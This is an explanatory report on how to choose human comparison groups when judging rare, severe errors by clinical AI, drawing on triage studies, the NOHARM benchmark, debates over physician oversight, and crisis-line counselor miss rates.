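# Choosing human baselines for judging rare, severe errors by clinical AI

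## What a human baseline is, and why rare severe errors are hard to compare

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance on the same task. In medicine, the people might be nurses sorting callers by urgency, counselors on a crisis line, or family doctors deciding what to do about an abnormal blood test. An error rate means little without such a comparison. A chatbot that misses one heart attack in twenty would be worse than a nurse who misses one in a hundred, but better than one who misses one in five.

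Severe errors are the hardest to compare. A severe error is one that could plausibly lead to death or lasting serious harm, such as telling a person with a stroke to wait until Monday. Most people who contact a health service have nothing so urgent, so a system can give thousands of them good answers before anyone learns how it handles the few who could die.

### Three uses of clinical AI

Clinical AI has three broad uses, which differ in who can catch an error before it does damage.

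Some systems advise the public directly. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, tells people with symptoms how urgently they should see a clinician. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it in a *Nature Medicine* study, and in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) they point out that ChatGPT Health's mistakes reach patients with no clinician in between.

Other systems advise a clinician, who can ignore the advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied this use with electronic consultations, the written questions that primary care physicians send to specialists. A clinician can stop bad advice but can also leave out good advice. In their randomized study, physicians often left out the AI's appropriate recommendations. Systems that draft replies to patients' messages also leave the final decision to a clinician. AHRQ, the US government's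 agency for research on health care quality, cites a finding that 7.1% of AI drafts posed a severe risk of harm. How many of those drafts would hurt anyone depends on how carefully the clinician reads them before sending.

In the third use, the system acts without a clinician. The standard example is autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Software examines the eye images and issues the result itself.

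An evaluator should choose what to measure based on how the system is used. The evaluator should measure the system's own output if it is a public chatbot or an autonomous screener, but if it is a tool that advises clinicians, the evaluator should measure the clinician's final decision with and without the tool.

### Error, harm and severity

PSNet's primer *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) defines an error as an act of commission or omission that leads to a bad outcome or has significant potential to do so. An error of commission is doing or advising something harmful, as in the primer's example of a nurse who gives one patient's pills to the man in the next bed. An error of omission is failing to do or advise something the patient needed. For example, a physician investigated a middle-aged man's rectal bleeding with only a limited examination of the lower bowel, found nothing,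 and reassured him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver.

The man in the next bed noticed that the pills were not his and did not take them. That error had potential harm but no actual harm, which safety researchers call a near miss. Often only luck determines whether an error causes harm. *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care before patients reach the hospital, gives the example of a crew that omits an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for a patient with chest discomfort. The same omission does no harm if the patient turns out not to have a heart problem, but delays treatment if the patient is having a major heart attack.

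Tests of AI nearly always measure potential harm, because no patient acts on the answers. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, if a clinician followed the recommendations as written. Much of the research on human error instead counts injuries that reviewers find in patients' charts. Comparing the two kinds of numbers makes the AI look worse than it is, because many human errors injure nobody and so are never counted.

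Judging severity requires a scale and a rule for applying it. *Analysis of Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* sorts incidents into six grades: a near miss, an incident that reached the patient without harm, mild damage, moderate damage such as a hospital stay, severe damage such as permanent disability, and death or near-death. A severe error is one that could plausibly lead to either of the last two grades, whether or not it did. Raters disagree about how to grade cases, so the result depends partly on how their disagreements are settled. Wu and colleagues called an action severe only when all three of its raters did, and otherwise moved it down a grade. Under a majority rule, their figures for severe actions would have been the same or higher.

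Omissions deserve as much attention as harmful advice. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. Omission scores were also higher in *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the two kinds of harm separately. Its six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 on omission harm, and none averaged above 0.61 on commission harm. Grading may explain some of this, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it. Still, a test that counts only dangerous statements would pass a system that says nothing useful. When Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, they found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

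Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) describes under-triage as underestimating how urgent a case is and over-triage as sending people to more care than they need. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a case when it recognized "early or mild" diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but recommended outpatient care for what is by definition an emergency. Sending someone with a simple urinary infection to the emergency department is over-triage, which uses money and a bed and can expose the patient to the risks of further tests and treatments. Reducing one error can increase the other. A system that sent everybody to the emergency department would never under-triage anyone, but it would over-triage everyone who didn't need emergency care.

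### The baseline is not the answer key

An evaluator collects a human baseline by giving people the same test as the AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging general AI systems, calls for both to have the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. It proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a test of general ability better than a test of prescribing. Because the right group depends on the test, evaluators need to report who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how long they had to answer.

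A reference standard, unlike a human baseline, is the set of answers that count as correct. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the usual arrangement, in which each patient undergoes both the test under study and the reference standard, and researchers estimate accuracy by comparing the results. The reference may be a better scan, but for medical advice it is usually the judgment of an expert panel.

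An expert panel that sets the correct answers doesn't measure how well clinicians would do on the same test. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians set the correct level of urgency for 60 vignettes, which are written case descriptions, using 75 guideline citations. They agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But no nurse or doctor then worked through the vignettes without the guidelines to hand. The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than the physicians had, but the study doesn't show how often a triage nurse would have done the same.

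There is some reason to think the answer is not zero. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same vignettes through six other models and had a physician assess a sample of the answers. On 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the key's accepted range only six times. Because disagreement had already surfaced on those 15, the fraction doesn't measure how clinicians perform in general, but it does show that a competent physician can fail against a key that three other physicians agreed on.

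Wu and colleagues used separate groups to write the answer key and take the test. The key came from 29 board-certified physicians, and 101 generalists then each wrote management plans for six cases. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same physicians for both. Three physicians answered yes-or-no questions about each case (can the patient manage at home, is a visit needed, is a test or referral needed), and the researchers scored each physician against the majority answer. The physicians matched it 90.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time. This method favored the physicians, because each one's vote had helped to make the key. With three voters and two options, at least two must side with the majority, so their average score could not have dropped below two-thirds even if all of them had guessed. The 90.5% is therefore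 a better measure of how much physicians agree with one another than of how often they are right.

The choice of reference can greatly affect how accurate an AI appears. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* follows one family of dental AI products that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. The software found 92.3% of the diseased teeth when judged against two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that judged it against three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference explains some unknown part of the gap. The second study included a human baseline, in which clinicians found 65.3%. Without that baseline, a reader could not tell whether 47.9% meant weak software or a disease that hardly shows on an ordinary X-ray.

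Many studies give no figure for human performance. Of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, eight compared the AI only with the reference standard. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, experts considering a trial of retinopathy screening agreed that trial reports should explain how the chosen reference relates to the care patients would otherwise receive.

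### Errors per emergency and errors per contact

Suppose a triage chatbot handles 10,000 contacts, of which 100 (1%) are emergencies, and it misses five of those emergencies. The same five errors can be correctly reported as 5% of emergencies or 0.05% of all contacts. The second rate is the first multiplied by the share of contacts that are emergencies: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Now suppose a nurse line takes the same mix of callers and misses ten of its 100 emergencies.

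| | Contacts | Emergencies | Missed | Missed, per emergency | Missed, per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nurse line | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The chatbot's error rate is half the nurses' on either measure. But if a journalist takes the chatbot's rate from a study that counts errors per emergency and the nurses' rate from a service report that counts them per call, they will be comparing 5% with 0.1%, and the chatbot will look fifty times as dangerous.

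Real services produce gaps of this size. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care telephone line, in which a clinician, typically a nurse, had made the second assessment. Emergency departments later classed 3,003 of the callers as needing very urgent or immediate care. The clinicians had judged that 493 of these could wait more than six hours. These 493 cases of potential under-triage make up 16.4% of the very urgent cases and 0.5% of the calls. ChatGPT Health's 51.6% seems about a hundred times worse than the clinicians' rate if compared with the 0.5%, but about three times worse if compared with the 16.4%. Even the second comparison is rough, because ChatGPT Health answered written cases while the clinicians spoke to real callers, some of whom may have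 deteriorated after hanging up.

Safety percentages can hide the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review in which out-of-hours telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of high-urgency patients, and 46% when researchers looked at high-risk groups.

Errors per emergency is the better figure for comparing skill, because it does not change when a service attracts more people with colds. Errors per contact shows how much harm a service might do at a given volume, and it depends on who calls. If emergencies made up 3% of contacts, a chatbot that missed 5% of emergencies would miss 15 people in 10,000 contacts. A vignette test cannot supply the rate per contact by itself, because its designers decide how many emergencies to include.

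### Few events, unrecorded errors and no agreed limit

Even with matching denominators, three difficulties remain. One is that studies record few severe errors. If 5 in 10,000 contacts are missed emergencies, a study of 2,000 real contacts would record one on average, and measuring rates this low takes far larger samples than most studies have. Researchers therefore write tests that contain many emergencies, but often still too few. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, an average of between one and two per chatbot, which is too few to say much about any one chatbot.

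The ChatGPT Health figure of 51.6% is also less reliable than it looks, because it rests on only four vignettes. Each had 16 versions, and the system got 33 of the 64 answers wrong. The vignettes covered two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system got all 128 answers right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the original four vignettes and measured under-triage of 17% when the models had to answer in the original format and 50% when they answered in free text.

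Another difficulty is that many human errors are never recorded. An AI test scores every answer, whereas a clinician's mistake enters the statistics only if someone notices it and writes it down. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured known cases of harm to hospitalized Medicare patients. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 events were absent, and that staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. Errors that hurt nobody are presumably recorded even less often. Searching the charts helps, but PSNet notes that even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place. A human error rate based on incident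 reports is therefore likely to be too low, and an AI system required to match it faces a standard that the clinicians themselves may not meet.

Finally, people disagree about what level of performance is good enough, including whether matching the average clinician should suffice. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested limits of 5% for under-triage and 25% to 35% for over-triage, accepting many unnecessary alarms to avoid missing an injury. Nguyen and colleagues looked for similar limits for digital symptom checkers and concluded that the evidence was too thin and inconsistent to recommend any acceptable error rate.

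## Choosing whom the AI is compared with

An AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on whom an evaluator compares it with. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues that pooled 83 studies of diagnosis. The AI models scored within 0.6 percentage points of non-expert physicians, but 15.8 points below experts. The comparison with non-experts would mislead a clinic that planned to use such a model in place of an expert.

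### Seven possible comparators

| Comparator | Question it answers | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No care | Is the system better than nothing? | Users would otherwise get no help |
| Counterfactual care | Are users better off than they would have been without the system? | The system adds a service, or people choose it for themselves |
| Average practitioner in the role | Can the system take over this job without making care worse? | The system replaces human staff |
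| Minimally competent practitioner | Does the system meet the standard for doing the job at all? | A regulator or health service is deciding whether to permit it |
| Specialist | Does the system match the person a generalist would ask? | The system replaces a referral |
| Panel of experts | How far does the system fall short of the best available judgment? | A panel makes the decision today |
| Clinician working with AI | Do the two do better together than either does alone? | A clinician has the final say, or someone proposes to remove the clinician |

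No care is the easiest comparator to beat. It is a suitable comparator for people who have no alternative, but few services have only such users. The comparison also depends on which cases are in the test. Doing nothing scores terribly when every patient needs treatment, but it would score very well among callers with colds, and a system that sent them all for blood tests could do worse.

Counterfactual care is the care, if any, that a person would have had if the AI system had not been available. For a public chatbot, it is usually a mixture: some users would have seen a doctor, some would have searched the web and others would have waited. Evaluators cannot observe what users would have done, and users who are asked can only guess. The mixture also shifts as a system becomes popular. When people who used to ring a nurse start asking a chatbot instead, the nurse's care becomes part of the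 baseline.

A randomized trial avoids guesswork about the comparison group, because some clinics get the system while others continue as before. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* describes such a trial in Kenyan primary care, where an AI tool advised the clinicians. The tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the main outcome, treatment failure. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of essentially the same tool found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. So a system can reduce measured errors without a detectable benefit to patients, although a trial that measures treatment failure after 14 days could easily miss a change in rare, severe harm.

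The average practitioner is the natural comparison when a system takes over a job, but practitioners vary widely. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists, on one common measure, so it would be no improvement on the other 22%. A few very poor performers can also lower the mean, which makes it easier to match than the typical practitioner.

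Physicians' working conditions also affect the comparison. In a Microsoft test on 56 difficult cases, an AI system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors normally use. With these resources, they might have narrowed the gap.

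Regulators already hold people to a standard of minimal competence through licensing, and Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing clinical AI too, according to the news site Axios. But nobody has measured the severe error rate of a barely competent doctor, and an exam pass mark can't substitute for that rate. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a model scored 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, but that score doesn't show how often the model would send home someone with a heart attack. Licensing bodies don't rely on such questions alone for people either. New doctors in the United Kingdom, for example, must also pass an assessment of clinical skills.

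Comparing a system with specialists is too harsh if the patients would never have seen one. A health service that judged a telephone triage system against emergency physicians might reject one that was safer than its own nurses. Comparing it with generalists on specialist problems is too lenient if the result is treated as a win over "physicians". In one study that Medical Economics describes, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The system had a large lead over internists working alone, but many internists would have asked for help with such cases.

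An expert panel usually supplies the reference standard, so its error rate is zero by definition and no AI system can beat it. A panel is a real comparator only where one makes the decision in ordinary practice, as when a hospital's cancer specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment. The evaluator then needs another source of correct answers, such as what later happened to the patients.

The last comparator, a clinician working with AI, can be tested in two ways. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, uses the term "human augmentation" when the pair outperforms the human alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair outperforms either one alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that augmentation is the relevant question for clinical practice, because regulators require human oversight. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested augmentation at Google.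 Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, and the share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw the AI's recommendations. A test of augmentation can't show whether the AI alone would have done even better.

### Deriving the comparator from the use

An evaluator can usually work out the right comparator from three questions.

1. Who will use the system, and what would they do without it? The evaluator lists the alternatives and estimates how many users would take each. The result is the counterfactual care, which is the main comparator for a system that adds a service and takes none away.
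2. What does the system replace? If a human role will shrink or disappear, the main comparator is the average person who now does that job, with the usual tools, hours and patients. If the system takes over only part of the job, the comparison should cover that part.
3. Who stands behind the answers? If a clinician approves each one, the evaluator compares clinicians who have the system with similar clinicians who don't. If the system passes some users on to a clinician, the test should include the handover. If nobody checks, the evaluator tests the system's own answers and adds the minimally competent practitioner as a floor, since no health service would knowingly let a person below that standard work unsupervised.

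A clinician who signs off on an AI's output may not be able to catch its errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the examining doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it takes extra documentation and exposes the doctor to liability if the tool was right. Evaluators therefore have to measure what doctors do in such cases and can't assume that a signature makes the system safe.

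Take a night-time crisis chat that answers people who are thinking of suicide. Suppose that 1,000 people in immediate danger use it in a year, and that it fails to recognize the danger in 20% of them. Without the chat, 300 would have called a crisis line that misses 10%, 100 would have gone to an emergency department that misses 5%, and 600 would have contacted nobody. (All these figures are invented.)

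| Without the chat | People | Missed without the chat | Missed with the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | 300 | 30 | 60 |
| Emergency department | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Nobody | 600 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 635 | 200 |

Although the chat misses twice as many people as the crisis line would, far fewer people go unnoticed overall. Counterfactual care is the main comparator because the chat adds a service at an hour when many people have none. But the 400 people who would have reached a human are worse off, so the evaluator should report their results separately. The operator could then try to pass them to a counselor. If the operator used the chat to justify closing the crisis line at night, the second question would apply and the counselors would become the main comparator.

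For a nurse advice line that wants to replace its nurses, the comparator is the average nurse on that line, using the line's own triage software and taking the same mix of calls. The baseline should also come from the step the system takes over. In the NHS 111 figures from Sexton and colleagues, clinicians judged that 16.4% of very urgent cases could wait. Those figures come from calls where a clinician made the second assessment, so they are a poor baseline for a system that answers the phone first. If a nurse will confirm each recommendation before the caller hears it, the comparison is between nurses with the system and nurses without it. If callers often hang up after a long wait, the baseline should include those who currently get no advice.

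In an electronic consultation, the primary care physician who asks the question remains responsible for the patient. An AI system that answers while the physician waits for the specialist's reply should make the physician's decisions in that period better than they would be without it. A system that replaces the specialist has to meet a higher standard, because it is compared with what the specialist would have written.

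### Several comparators on the same cases: NOHARM

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is set in electronic consultations. It compares doing nothing, generalist physicians, generalists with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists results from an earlier version, which covered 31 models and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. NOHARM's July 2026 revision replaced those results and added a randomized study of physicians.

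The benchmark has 100 base cases, all real consultations from Stanford Health Care, with ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants, which change details that physicians judged irrelevant to the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants than on the base cases. For each base case, the researchers listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. For each of the 4,249 actions, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly the patient could suffer if a clinician wrongly took or omitted it. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

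The range of 2.9% to 24.6% for potential severe harm comes from the main analysis of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before they answer. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement, gives 2.9% as the result for AMBOSS's own tool, although Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. Even the worst model had severe errors in a third fewer cases than the 37% for an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This is only weak support for the models, because all these patients already had a physician.

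The 101 generalists who took the test worked mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each handled six of the base cases, two under each of three conditions. One condition allowed the internet and medical references but no AI. Another also allowed physicians to chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the third let them use anything they liked. Because every physician worked under every condition, which is called a crossover design, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out.

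The score was a severity-weighted F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Serious actions count for more, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe harm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

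A plan with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it, but even those who used AI scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

Wu and colleagues report only the composite score for the physicians, not a severe-harm rate, and one cannot be calculated from the other. Missing one severe action lowers recall as much as missing three moderate ones, so two physicians with the same score can differ in how often they endanger a patient. The range of 2.9% to 24.6% therefore cannot be compared with a human rate. NOHARM shows that leading models write better plans than generalists by its own measure, but not whether they make severe errors less often, or by how much. An earlier version compared models with ten internists on 30 of the cases and concluded that some models were already safer, but its safety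 score was also a weighted composite. The newer study could supply a severe-harm rate for physicians, because the same automatic grader checked their plans action by action.

Specialists wrote NOHARM's answer key but did not take the test, so NOHARM can't show whether an AI system could replace them. Its human baseline is suitable for judging a system that helps a generalist who is waiting for a specialist's reply.

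The study measures potential harm, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating their rates as real-world event rates. The strict scoring of omissions often misses implied actions. This raises the models' error rates and may raise physicians' rates more, because busy doctors tend to write short plans and leave out obvious steps. The requirement for unanimity lowers the measured error rates. The researchers recruited volunteer physicians through social media and academic mailing lists, so these physicians may not represent the average generalist.

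The raters also ignored cost. A long list of tests is more likely to include the one that matters, and AI systems tend to write long lists. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Some of the models' advantage on NOHARM may come from ordering more.

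### Whether a clinician improves on the AI alone

Many physicians assume that doctors who use AI will provide the best care. Robert Wachter has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class". Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagree in their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than physicians, they say, a physician who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

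If they are right, the clinician working with AI is the wrong standard for safety, and requiring a human to approve every decision could cause deaths.

Their main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to Medical Economics, pairing helped when the humans were better than the AI at the start, and hurt when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarizes what appears to be the same review, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

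*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomized studies that give scores for all three arrangements. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the physicians' gain from using AI divided by the AI's lead over unaided physicians.

| Study | Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
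| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management reasoning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis in a list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

AI alone scored highest in all three studies, but its lead over the assisted physicians ranged from less than one point to 16. The two studies by Goh and colleagues used only six and five written cases, and all three studies tested models that are now old.

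In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explains why better AI makes human correction riskier: if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. A little algebra shows when this holds. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *w* the share of its good answers that the clinician spoils. The pair then has an error rate of

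*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

which is lower than *e* only if *w* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). Suppose the clinician corrects half of the AI's errors. With an error rate of 24.6%, the worst on NOHARM, the clinician could spoil up to 16% of the good answers and still be useful. At 2.9% the limit falls to 1.5%, and at Emanuel's 0.1% it is about one good answer in 2,000.

For severe errors, though, *w* should count only the changes that could kill or seriously injure someone. A doctor who adds an unnecessary ECG makes the plan slightly worse but doesn't endanger the patient. Clinicians could therefore lower the average quality of the AI's plans and still prevent deaths, if their useless changes are mostly harmless and their useful ones often correct dangerous errors. We can't tell whether this happens from the average scores that Emanuel and his co-authors rely on.

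NOHARM supports part of their argument. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored lower than many AI systems did on their own, and often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. Similarly, the radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave the AI's output too little weight and, on average, did no better with it than without it.

But Wu and colleagues also found that the physicians and the AI made different errors. In 222 responses in which a physician had exchanged messages with GPT-5.4, the AI had suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out, and the physicians had thought of appropriate actions that the AI missed. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to the physicians' own plans produced higher scores than the physicians achieved, and higher than GPT-5.4 achieved as the physicians had used it. So the physicians did have something to contribute, but the usual way of combining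 the two, in which the physician decides which of the AI's suggestions to keep, failed.

The combined plans were hypothetical. The physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case, so the model as they used it may have performed well below its best. Wu and colleagues do not show that the combination would outperform the strongest AI systems working alone. The finding also does not prove that the second opinion must come from a human. When the study's AI models reviewed plans, review by a different model raised scores by 2.6 points more than a model's review of its own work.

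Other evidence on whether physicians and AI do better together than either does alone is mixed. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study of end-of-life care, found that 85.4% of explanations that physicians had revised from AI drafts were rated highly for medical validity, against 64.6% of those by physicians alone and 53.3% of those by AI alone. However, writing a careful explanation is very different from spotting a missed emergency. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI-assisted physicians had 1.24 times the odds of success of the AI alone, but the confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44 is compatible with a large advantage for either.

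Ranji, a co-author of NOHARM, objects that most of the evidence for AI concerns steps in care, often with simulated patients, rather than what happens to patients afterwards. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that few of the studies took place in real clinics. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them. Patients' preferences affect whether they will use a system, but they don't show which arrangement misses fewer heart attacks.

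To decide whether a clinician should keep the final say, an evaluator needs to count severe errors in at least three groups on the same cases: clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. More than one way of combining them is worth testing. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its opinion only when they were unsure. NOHARM's results suggest another arrangement, in which clinicians can add to the AI's plan but need a stated reason to remove anything from it. Whichever arrangement works best, the clinicians-alone group is essential. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors' rate of missed diagnoses is high but that "we don't know exactly how high", and he gave this lack of data as one reason to run these studies.

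## How often crisis counselors miss suicide risk, and how AI compares

Crisis lines are one of the few health services where researchers have listened to ordinary staff at work and counted what they missed. The most detailed counts come from calls made in 2003 and 2004. Later studies are smaller or measure something else, so a human baseline for a crisis chatbot has to start with figures more than twenty years old.

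### Listening in on crisis calls

Mishara and colleagues (2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US centers for *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*. The monitors listened without taking part and rated what each counselor did. The researchers concluded that counselors did not systematically assess suicide risk and that the quality of help varied greatly between centers.

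*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that counselors did not ask 723 of 1,431 crisis callers about suicide. That is 50.5% of crisis callers, but only 28% of all the calls monitored. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a systematic review, reports that counselors fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls, for reasons such as a lack of empathy or respect. In four calls, the counselor told the caller to go ahead with suicide.

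Failing to ask is an error, but often a harmless one, because many people who call in a crisis are not suicidal. A second study that Joiner and colleagues describe gives some idea of how many suicidal callers counselors miss. It covered eight crisis lines, whose counselors had classed 1,085 callers as suicidal and 1,617 as not. Researchers later interviewed 801 of the callers classed as not suicidal, and 52 of them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. About half of the 52 said they had told the counselor.

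If 6.5% of all 1,617 had such thoughts, counselors missed about 105 suicidal callers and recognized 1,085, a miss rate of roughly 9%. This rough estimate assumes that the people who gave interviews resembled those who didn't, and that the study recruited both groups at similar rates. Most of the 105 misses would not have been severe errors, because suicidal thoughts are much more common than immediate danger.

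The clearest severe errors involve callers who had already begun a suicide attempt. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) reports the outcomes of 33 such calls among the 2,611.

| What happened | Calls |
|---|---|
| The center sent emergency services | 6 |
| The caller stopped or put off the attempt | 8 |
| The caller refused help, and the center apparently sent none | 9 |
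| The counselor made no effort to stop the attempt or send help | 10 |

Whether the nine refusals count as errors depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to a caller's wishes. The accreditation standards of the time called for rescue services whenever a life was at risk. By that rule, counselors failed 19 of the 33 callers, or 58%. An evaluator who thinks counselors should respect a refusal would count only the other ten, or 30%. The two counts are 0.7% and 0.4% of all 2,611 calls, respectively.

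The 30% comes from only 33 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The monitors first classed more than 180 calls as attempts in progress, but kept only the 33 that left no reasonable doubt. They could not confirm that a caller was really in danger or tell what happened after the caller hung up.

Another study from the same period supports this. Counselors at eight centers reported on 88 callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling, and said they had not sent emergency services to 54 of them (61%). Some of those 54 may not have needed an ambulance, because the actions varied in how dangerous they were.

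These results led the network to adopt common standards for assessing risk in 2007 and a policy on callers in immediate danger in 2008. The policy requires centers to get emergency medical care to anyone whose attempt is in progress, with or without consent. The 2003–2004 calls predate these rules, so today's counselors may do better.

### Differences between centers

No single miss rate applies to all crisis counselors, because centers differ so much. Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, monitored 241 calls at ten California lines for the research organization RAND. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one center to 57% at another. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* gives an average of 24 calls per center, so each center's figure is imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely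 to explain the gap.

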